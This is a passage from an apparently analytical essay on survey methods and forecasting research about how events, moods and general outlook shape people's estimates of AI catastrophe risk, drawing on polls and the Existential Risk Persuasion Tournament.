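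The effect is plausibly likely to appear in judgments of AI risk, but this is still a conjecture. None of the experiments in this section asked about AI, and the argument from missing base rates predicts a larger effect but gives no estimate of its size. Researchers could test the conjecture by asking the same people a range of questions twice, a week apart, to see how much each answer changes when nothing has happened. They could then put a random half of a new sample in a bad mood and see whether it shifts the unstable answers most. The effect should also be smaller for a superforecaster who has written out her reasons for saying 0.1 percent, and can return to that answer on a bad day, than for someone who first thinks about AI catastrophe when the interviewer asks.

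## How elections, attacks and disasters reach technology risk judgments

Experimenters can test how a sad story affects risk estimates by giving it to half the participants and comparing them with the rest. They cannot do this with an election, a terrorist attack or an earthquake, because everyone lives through the same event, so researchers compare answers from before and after it. If poll respondents' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is higher on Wednesday than on Monday, Tuesday's bad news may have made people gloomier, but the same gap can appear without any change in mood.

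### What a before-and-after gap contains

Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, count more than 30 such comparisons in three leading political science journals since 2015. They define the effect of an event as the difference between a person's truthful answer after living through it and the answer she would have given if it had not happened. Nobody can observe that second answer, so researchers use earlier interviews in its place. This lets in four kinds of error:

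measured gap = effect of the event + demographic bias + temporal bias + anticipation bias + differential misreporting

Demographic bias arises when different kinds of people answer a survey before and after an event. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans say the risks of AI are very serious. Suppose Democrats lose an election and are too disheartened to answer the phone, so their share of the sample falls by ten points and the Republican share rises by ten. The share of respondents who call the risks very serious would then fall by 2.4 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

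Temporal bias comes from anything else that changed between the two rounds. For example, an AI company might have released an alarming model on the day of the earthquake. Bertoli and colleagues suggest interviewing at the same time of day and on the same days of the week in both rounds, and checking whether the weather differed.

Anticipation bias arises when people see an event coming. Suppose a voter would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent if her side lost the election and 20 percent if it won, and she thinks each result equally likely. Before the election, she should say 25 percent. After a defeat she says 30, so the survey records a rise of 5 points, although her estimates for the two results differ by 10. Her mood can also worsen before the election if she has been dreading the result for weeks. People don't see earthquakes coming, so this bias should be negligible for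 them.

Differential misreporting means that the gap between what people believe and what they say changes from one survey round to the next. Expressive responding is one form of it, because it changes what people say without changing what they believe.

Even if a firm eliminated all four errors, it would know only that the event changed people's answers, not why. A survey would show the same rise in perceived risk whether an election changed people's expectations about AI regulation or just made them gloomy.

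### Four ways to survey around an event

The cheapest method is to use a survey that was already under way when the event happened. Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what’s a survey researcher to do?* (2019) describes a telephone survey in South Korea that had been running for about two weeks when Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un met in Singapore on June 12, 2018. The researchers divided the respondents by interview date, checked that the two groups had similar profiles, and weighted each group separately to match the population. Confidence in Trump was 43 percent before the summit and 48 percent after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a regression adjusting for age, sex and education did find more confidence after the summit.

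As a kind of placebo test, they also looked at South Koreans' confidence in Shinzo Abe, the Japanese prime minister, who had no part in the summit. It was 10 percent in both periods. If South Koreans had become more cheerful about politicians in general, or if more trusting people had answered later, Abe's rating should have risen too.

This method largely avoids anticipation bias when the event is a surprise, but the other errors remain. The South Korean interviewers called each number up to seven times, so the later group could have included more people who are hard to reach, such as young people and those who work long hours. In Greece, a snap election fell in the middle of a 2019 survey that interviewers were conducting region by region, so the researchers compared only regions with interviews from both before and after the election. People on the right, whose side had won, seemed more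 satisfied with democracy afterwards, while people on the left were about as satisfied as before.

A survey firm might try to control the mix of respondents with quotas, such as a set number of young men in each round. Bertoli and colleagues show that this can make the bias worse. If young men are harder to find after the event, interviewers may have to use payments or repeated requests to recruit a different sort of young man. The groups interviewed before and after the event will then match on age and sex but differ in outlook.

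A rolling cross-section deals with this better. The firm draws one large sample at the start and randomly decides who gets a call on which day, so the people it calls before and after the event differ only by chance. Those who answer may still differ, because some people will answer only in one of the two periods. A man who follows the news closely might refuse interviews in the week after an attack because he is busy watching the coverage, and his absence would lower that week's average worry. An earlier study by Jordi Muñoz and colleagues found links between respondents' characteristics and their interview dates in two widely used surveys of this kind.

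A panel interviews the same people twice, which eliminates differences between the groups. It cannot remove the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime, and the first interview can change the second answer. The woman may repeat her earlier answer of 24 percent to be consistent. If a fifth of respondents did that, a true average rise of 5 points would show up as 4. Or being asked about AI catastrophe for the first time may lead her to read about it, so that her Wednesday answer reflects her reading and not Tuesday's event. Bertoli and colleagues expect this when people have not thought much about a topic, which is true of most respondents on AI catastrophe.

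A proposed design, the dual randomized survey, avoids asking anyone the same question twice. The survey firm writes two questionnaires, for example one on AI and one on public transport. It gives each person one of them at random before the event and the other afterwards, then drops anyone who did not complete both. The people who answered the AI questions before the event differ only by chance from those who answered them afterwards, and nobody has an earlier AI answer to repeat.

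The transport questions must not affect people's views of AI, and neither questionnaire can be so tedious that people skip the next one. The method also gives up a panel's main strength, which is comparing each person with themselves. Bertoli and colleagues simulated an event that raised answers by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, with a fifth of panel members repeating their first answers. The panel was more accurate with 1,000 people, but the dual design became more accurate at about 3,500. When fewer than a tenth of panel members repeated their first answers, the panel was more accurate even with 10,000 people.

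The dual design also requires the researcher to know in advance when the event will happen. It suits elections, but an attack or an earthquake can only interrupt a study already under way.

### Swedish students after the tsunami

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by reminding a random half of their participants of a disaster that everyone has lived through. Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic did this in Sweden a few months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 (*Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, 2008). More than six hundred Swedes, many of them on vacation, were dead or missing, out of a population of nine million.

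In the first study, half of the 105 participants wrote down the first three images that the word "tsunami" brought to mind, and the rest did the same for the word "round". On a scale from 0 to 6, the tsunami group rated themselves sadder (2.71 against 0.99), more afraid (1.99 against 0.53) and angrier (2.04 against 0.46). They were also less satisfied with their lives, and they saw their futures as shorter and with fewer possibilities (4.80 against 3.22 on a seven-point scale). Because the reminder raised both fear and anger, the study cannot show whether the two emotions have opposite effects.

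In the second study, 125 participants rated how likely 15 good and bad events were to happen to them, such as marrying someone wealthy, having a heart attack before 50 or developing gum problems. One group got no reminder of the tsunami. The other two wrote about it and then listed other major natural disasters from the past hundred years. One of these groups had to name two, which is easy, and the other had to name six, which is hard.

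| Group | Outlook on the 15 events (lower is more pessimistic) | Satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | −0.19 | 4.86 |
| Tsunami, then two disasters | −0.96 | 3.82 |
| Tsunami, then six disasters | −0.22 | 3.95 |

Participants who named two disasters were much more pessimistic than those who got no reminder. Those who named six were not, although they were nearly as dissatisfied with their lives as those who named two. The researchers propose that people who struggle to think of a sixth disaster conclude that disasters are rare, and so stop trusting their bad feeling as a guide to their own risks. The feeling stays, so people would have to repeat the exercise before each new judgment.

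This account has a gap because the study had no group that listed six disasters without first thinking about the tsunami. Listing six might make anyone more optimistic, whatever their mood, and so offset the effect of the reminder without removing it. The explanation also suggests that the method would be hard to use for AI. There is no past AI catastrophe to list, so respondents would find the task impossible and might lower their estimates for that reason alone.

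Participants who had just written about the tsunami almost certainly knew what had upset them, yet those in the easy condition still gave gloomier answers about their jobs and health. This challenges the idea that public events should do little harm to judgment because everyone knows why they feel bad. Perhaps knowing the source of a mood protects people only when something prompts them to ask whether the mood is relevant.

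There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to a poll about AI. Each group had only about 35 to 50 people, and effects this large from samples this small have tended to shrink when researchers repeated the work. None of the 15 questions concerned a technological catastrophe. Both groups had lived through the tsunami, so the study measured the effect of being reminded of it on the day of the study, not the effect of the tsunami itself. In separate national surveys, the same researchers found that Swedes' negative emotions had weakened considerably six months after the disaster. But a reminder can bring those emotions back, and a pollster could accidentally provide one by first asking about a disaster in the news.

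### When the presidency changes hands

Unlike a tsunami, an election makes some people happy. When the presidency changes parties, Republicans and Democrats reverse their expectations for the economy, even though neither group's finances have changed overnight. After Donald Trump won in 2016, Republicans became much more optimistic about the economy and Democrats much less so, and the two groups switched again after Joe Biden won in 2020.

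If people believe these forecasts, they should act on them. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber reported in 2009 that spending after presidential elections rose in counties that favored the winner, relative to counties that favored the loser. Mary McGrath reexamined the question in 2017 and found little support for this pattern. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou likewise found large partisan swings in expectations without matching swings in household spending. People may still have been sincere, since a Democrat can honestly expect a recession under a Republican president and still think that her own job is safe.

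Paying people for correct answers is a more direct way to separate what they believe from partisan cheerleading. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Americans factual questions whose answers reflect well on one party or the other, such as how some measure had changed under a particular president. They offered a random part of the sample small payments for correct answers, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. In one experiment they also paid a smaller sum to people who said they did not know, and the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

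The second payment matters because someone who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing in her party's favor. Much of the apparent disagreement about facts was therefore a mixture of party loyalty and ignorance.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found much the same in a 2015 paper on perceptions of the economy, using nationally representative samples. Some respondents could earn money for accuracy, while others saw only a message asking them to answer accurately. Both methods narrowed the gap between the parties.

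These experiments don't show that all partisan answers are insincere. Participants who want the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. James Fahey also found little sign that Republicans said the 2020 election was stolen to show party loyalty rather than because they believed it.

Researchers can pay people for accurate answers about last year's unemployment because they can look up the figure, but they can't look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Asking people to answer accurately would be easier to apply to AI risk because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Payment could also work for related factual questions, such as whether Congress has passed a particular AI law. If Democrats and Republicans gave different answers to those questions only when unpaid, part of the party gap in AI risk estimates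 would probably be expressive too.

### Concern about AI since 2021

The longest-running comparable series on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

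Nearly all of that rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The December interviews began two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 came out the following March. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI grew from 26 to 33 percent over the same months. People were learning what the technology could do, and a change of mind for that reason is not contamination by unrelated moods or events.

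Since 2023, the overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed. But it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. A national mood that made everyone more pessimistic would not by itself explain these opposite changes. The share of young people who think AI will reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, which suggests that their concern grew for a reason related to AI.

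Other questions give different trends. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Someone looking for the effect of an event in 2025 or 2026 would find a rise of eight points in this series and two in the other. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change in views about AI's effect on jobs between September 2025 and February 2026. In autumn 2026, 64 percent told an AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast (reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)), but a single reading cannot show a trend.

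### Democrats and Republicans

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. The table shows that change and later ones. Its first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the next two from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and the last two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

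| Share who say this (percent) | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to June 2025 | 46 to 51 | 59 to 50 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI well | 2024 to February 2026 | 54 to 74 | 70 to 61 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 to February 2026 | 59 to 65 | 60 to 53 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | February–March to June–July 2026 | 45 to 41 | 38 to 36 |
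| Oppose new data centers in their area | February–March to June–July 2026 | 57 to 69 | 39 to 54 |

The first three rows span the change from Biden to Trump, and in each one Democrats became more negative and Republicans less negative. In the last two rows, the president did not change and both parties moved in the same direction. We would expect this pattern if who is president affects how people feel about AI.

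We would also expect this pattern if people were reasoning about AI. The question about the government's ability to regulate refers to a different government in 2026 than in 2024, so a Democrat who trusted Biden's officials and distrusts Trump's hasn't changed her mind. The row on companies is more informative, because the companies are largely the same. The difference between the parties swung by 13 points on that question, compared with 29 points on the question about the government. But the smaller swing could also rest on evidence. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the parties' views of AI companies and notes that the new administration reversed federal oversight measures. A Democrat could reasonably expect companies to behave worse under fewer rules.

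The figures also don't show when concern shifted. The 2023 and 2025 surveys were almost two years apart, and Trump was in office for only the last five months of that period. Republicans may have become less concerned, or Democrats more concerned, well before the election.

How divided the parties are over AI depends on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), a national survey from October 2025, concludes that AI is not a polarized issue. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against a federal block on state AI laws. Regulation had strong support among both Trump and Harris voters, and about 80 percent of all respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. But by September 2026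 the parties were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are very serious.

### Looking for an unrelated event

None of these surveys isolates the effect of an unrelated event on concern about AI. The surveys are months or years apart, and AI was in the news throughout, so they can show only whether unrelated bad news has had a large and lasting effect.

The Annenberg survey comes closest to a test because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. Oliphant (2026) reports in *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* that Americans' concern about gasoline prices rose sharply over roughly those months. Higher gasoline prices are hardly evidence about what AI will do to the country over ten years. If gloom about prices spread to AI, more people should have expected harm from AI by summer.

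Among people interviewed twice, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect fell by 1.4 points (95 percent interval: a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3). This makes a large spillover from the price rises unlikely but is only weak evidence against a small one. Nobody measured whether the price rises had lowered people's moods, and good news about AI could have offset some added pessimism.

Over the same four months, opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points. A general bad mood should have affected answers about both data centers and AI in general, so by the test drawn from Johnson and Tversky's experiments, this looks more like a response to information. People had reasons to think about data centers in particular, some of which may have involved prices. In the spring, 38 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. A person worried about energy bills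 could sensibly oppose a nearby data center without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

The panel also gives some evidence against the argument that mood must matter more for AI because people have no settled views about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center found a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers about AI's effect on the country in two rounds four months apart. That is about as high as the correlation Lucas reported for life satisfaction when interviewers asked twice within an hour. The figure appears to leave out people who said they were unsure, so it covers those with the firmest opinions. A broad judgment that AI will be good or bad for the country is also easier to keep steady than an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Still, most people seem to have an opinion of AI that lasts through four months of other news.

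All of these polls could have missed a short-lived effect. The Annenberg researchers did their summer interviews in two batches, June 16–28 and July 7–19, with about 650 people in each and a margin of error of about 5 points. A disaster in the first days of July would have had to move the average by about 7 points between the batches for the change to be distinguishable from chance. A mood that fades within days would have passed by the second batch.

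An election offers a better opportunity because its date is known years ahead. A firm could run a dual randomized survey around it and ask about the probability of an AI catastrophe in one questionnaire. It could also ask about a danger that the result does not affect, such as a large asteroid strike, using that question as the researchers in South Korea used Abe. If the losing side's estimates rose for the asteroid as well as for AI, their view of the winner's AI policy could not be the whole explanation.

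## Why people who fear one catastrophe tend to fear the others

In a survey that asks about both AI and an asteroid strike, people who give a high probability for one danger are likely to give a high probability for the other, even when nothing bad has happened recently. If the reason is a gloomy temperament, it raises those people's estimates every day, so comparing one day's answers with another's will not reveal it.

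Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### Four months of forecasting the end of the world

The tournament had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Other questions covered shorter-range subjects such as AI benchmarks and the cost of hydrogen.

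Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally it showed each team the others' forecasts. People could revise their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons. The institute paid for accurate short-range forecasts, useful explanations and correct predictions of what other participants would say.

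The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The pathogen figures come from Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), and the others come from Karger's interview.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
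| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Any other pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade each other.

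### The case for bias

Matt Clancy, an economist at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is good for the world if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses. The answer depended heavily on whether he believed the experts or the superforecasters, because the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk from such viruses about 140 times as high. On the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare, while on the superforecasters' figures that threshold is at least 20,000 years.

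Clancy preferred the superforecasters' estimates, partly because of what he calls correlated pessimism. Someone who fears AI has a good reason to fear engineered pathogens too, since AI may help people make them. So he looked at dangers that AI should not affect, using the tournament's question about the chance that asteroids, comets, solar flares, supervolcanoes or exploding stars would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave 0.14 percent, while the third least worried gave 0.01 percent.

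Progress in machine learning does not make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth, so people's views on AI should not predict their views on asteroids. Yet the two groups' estimates of asteroid risk differed by a factor of 14, or 2.6 in log-odds. Sound reasoning might even lead people who expect powerful AI to worry less about asteroids. Someone who expects very capable AI within decades could expect it to help deflect them, and someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2060 should see a slightly lower chance that an asteroid will do so in 2080.

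Clancy infers that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and he thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong. People who are pessimistic about catastrophes in general may want to study them and so become experts. He sees no similar reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would take up forecasting and do well at it. Forecasters also find out when they have been too optimistic, because their questions resolve. An expert on nuclear war can overestimate the danger for a whole career without any event showing it.

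The pathogen forecasts in the table give this argument some extra support. If the experts were more worried because they knew more about genetic engineering, the gap between the groups should be smaller for pathogens that nobody has engineered. It is only slightly smaller, at 0.9 in log-odds compared with 1.0 for engineered pathogens. But experts on biological threats also know more about ordinary pandemics, so their higher forecasts may still reflect knowledge.

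Clancy also relies on how well the participants predicted one another's forecasts, which he takes as a sign of how well they understood other people's arguments. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others' forecasts best put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the fifth who did worst put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk expected other people's long-range estimates of that risk to be higher than they were. These participants' own forecasts were unusually extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

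### Sound reasons for estimates to rise together

Predicting other people's views well may not show much understanding, though. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1.1 percent can predict the superforecasters' median of 1 percent almost exactly by assuming they agree with her, but an expert who says 32 percent will be far off if he assumes the same.

People can also reason their way to several high estimates at once. Karger suggests that participants may differ in how fragile they think the world is. In his example, people who think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War may also expect governments to handle AI badly, while people who think the danger was never great may expect governments to cope.

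Suppose that each of several catastrophes has a 10 percent chance of happening if governments fail to cooperate and a 1 percent chance if they succeed. Someone who thinks failure is 80 percent likely should give each catastrophe 8.2 percent, while someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely should give each one 2.8 percent. The first person's estimates are all about three times as high because the two disagree about cooperation, not because they differ in temperament. One event can also raise several risks. The concerned participants in the 2023 study thought an AI catastrophe would be more likely if major powers went to war. Karger suggests that they may have expected such a war to speed up investment in AI, which could make biological threats worse.

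It is harder, but possible, to explain the answers about asteroids this way. The question was about deaths, and the number of deaths after a huge volcanic eruption would depend on whether governments shared food and kept order. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 0.2 percent chance of a natural disaster large enough to threaten a tenth of humanity. The least worried third would be consistent in answering 0.01 percent if they thought such a disaster would kill that many people 5 percent of the time. The most worried third would be consistent in answering 0.14 percent if they thought it would do so 70 percent of the time. That is a very large disagreement about resilience, so fragility probably explains only part of the gap.

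Part of the correlation may also come from how people handle tiny probabilities. Few people have a feel for the difference between one chance in 700 and one in 10,000, and someone who rarely goes below a tenth of a percent will give higher answers about every rare disaster. If all the questions are about bad outcomes, this habit can look exactly like pessimism. In a separate survey of the public, the tournament team found that asking for odds instead of percentages changed estimates of extinction risk enormously.

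The table also contains a result that counts against Clancy's view. If the experts were simply gloomier people, they should have given higher estimates than the superforecasters for everything. Their estimates were 7 or 8 times higher for AI and nuclear weapons, but the two groups gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural causes. Karger had thought that experts might be more concerned about every danger, but this result changed his mind. He thinks the groups agreed more easily about natural causes because scientists have a long record of asteroid strikes to work from.

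Both results can be true. Clancy compared people by how much they feared AI and looked at disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, while Karger compared people by profession and looked at extinction. A general outlook may therefore explain why some people give higher risk estimates than others for all catastrophes, but explain little of the gap between experts and superforecasters over AI, which Clancy wanted it to explain.

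### Who ends up in each group

Clancy's account of how pessimists become experts is plausible, but there was also selection in who joined the tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks small. If others stayed away for the same reason, superforecasters as a whole are even less worried than the ones in the tournament. Karger adds that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to spend the time reducing the risks.

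About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat human extinction as an urgent problem. People in the same movement often read the same books, and Karger recalls an expert who based forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, which gives estimates for many catastrophes. Readers who accept or reject all of Ord's estimates will have correlated estimates of their own, even if they are not pessimists.

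Clancy's claim that forecasting would not attract people biased toward low estimates is doubtful. Most questions in short-range tournaments concern events that don't happen or quantities that change slowly, so people who expect tomorrow to resemble today will do well and may become superforecasters. Their caution is useful for predicting the price of gold but could mislead them about a technology that has no precedent. They could also apply it to AI, pathogens and asteroids alike, just as a gloomy person is pessimistic about all three.

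### Were the low estimates accurate?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did on those.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, so people who gave low estimates of catastrophe had not been more accurate than people who gave high ones.

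On AI, superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
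| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The gap between forecasts and actual progress has widened since, as AI systems have moved from olympiad problems to open research problems. In 2024, Karger noticed the same tendency in forecasts of how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by the end of that year. The superforecasters predicted $35 million and the experts $65 million, and he expected both to be too low.

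These results weaken one of Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters, which is that feedback corrects their mistakes. Their feedback had come mainly from geopolitics and did not prepare them for AI. But a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how dangerous it is. The institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so the people who predicted the gold medal were not necessarily the most worried.

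Experts were more overoptimistic than superforecasters about green technology, which general pessimism doesn't easily explain. For 2024, the median expert forecast a price of $3.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but in both fields the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did. The specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI but less accurate on climate.

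These results did not exist when Clancy wrote in May 2024, and he relied on two small pieces of evidence. One was a study of forecasts about development projects, in which academics and superforecasters were equally good at single best guesses but superforecasters were better at giving ranges. The other was a 2014 report in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. Only one attack happened, which fits the low estimates best. But if attacks occur independently and 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was still about a one in four chance of seeing one or none. The record is therefore evidence against the high estimates but only weak evidence against the middle ones.

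Clancy thought there was about a three in four chance that the superforecasters were right. After the 2025 check, that looks somewhat too high for questions about AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

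### What the two camps in 2023 disagreed about

The institute's 2023 study tested more directly whether outlook explains views of AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it tested four possible explanations.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet by the end the concerned group's median forecast was still 20 percent and the skeptics' 0.12 percent, so poor communication was not the main cause of the disagreement. The disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one of the best short-range questions the institute found would close only about 5 percent of the gap when it resolves in 2030.

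The explanations that the evidence supported were different long-run expectations and different views of how the world works. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being.

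People who see a 30 percent chance of that are hardly optimistic about AI, and the concerned group was not pessimistic about everything. Karger reports that the concerned participants were much more confident than the skeptics that people's lives would be good if powerful AI arrived and humanity survived. General pessimism should have lowered that estimate too. The concerned group expected AI to change everything quickly, for better or worse, while the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

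That difference in outlook would by itself make people's estimates of different risks correlate. Someone who expects rapid change should give higher estimates for both AI and engineered pathogens, but not for asteroids. The two sides also differed over whether people can hold back a dangerous technology. The skeptics gave a 20 percent chance that someone would develop powerful AI but that human decisions or high costs would prevent its wide use. The concerned group gave this a 4 percent chance.

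The institute also found that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader objected in a comment on the summary that this is a general difference in outlook only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study covered little besides AI, so it can't show which is true. The institute also recruited people because they disagreed sharply about AI, so the results describe two camps rather than forecasters in general.

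### Lasting outlooks in the general public

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg coined the term "general risk sensitivity" for a person's tendency to rate all kinds of hazards as large, or all of them as small. If this tendency is real, people who rate the risks of AI as high should also tend to give high ratings to dangers that AI could not cause.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used a statistical method to sort 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into four groups with similar answers to nine questions about AI. The most alarmed group contained 29 percent of the people. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious a problem its members considered speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and similar hazards in their own communities.

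AI does not cause drunk driving, so this comes close to repeating the asteroid comparison with ordinary people. Rafe and colleagues explain the pattern with the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people judge all dangers through a settled view of how society should work. The pattern could also arise because some people choose the strongest answer on any scale, or because other characteristics, such as age, affect both sets of answers. The survey asked about seriousness and concern, so it does not show that the alarmed group would give a higher probability of an AI catastrophe.

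The pattern did not hold for one survey question, which asked whether AI would drive better or worse than people. A group's answers followed how much it trusted AI, not how worried it was. Asking for a comparison seems to bring out what people think about AI itself, while asking how bad something is leaves more room for their general outlook to affect the answer.

Beliefs about the end of the world are another kind of outlook. In *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues report six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans. About a third of the Americans thought the world would end within their lifetime. Billet and colleagues measured how soon people expected the end, whether they thought humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they felt over it, and whether they thought it would be good or bad. They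 then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological dangers.

According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Two people who are equally sure the world is about to end can therefore respond to the same danger in opposite ways, and one may even welcome the end, which a single score for pessimism would miss.

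It is also unclear whether a general expectation of catastrophe leads to specific fears or the other way around. Anyone who thinks AI has a 24 percent chance of destroying civilization must give at least a 24 percent chance to civilization being destroyed by something. Fear of one danger can make a person expect the end of the world, so a link between the two does not prove that the general outlook came first. Statistical models that split people's answers into a shared part and a part specific to each danger have the same problem.

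### An outlook is not a mood

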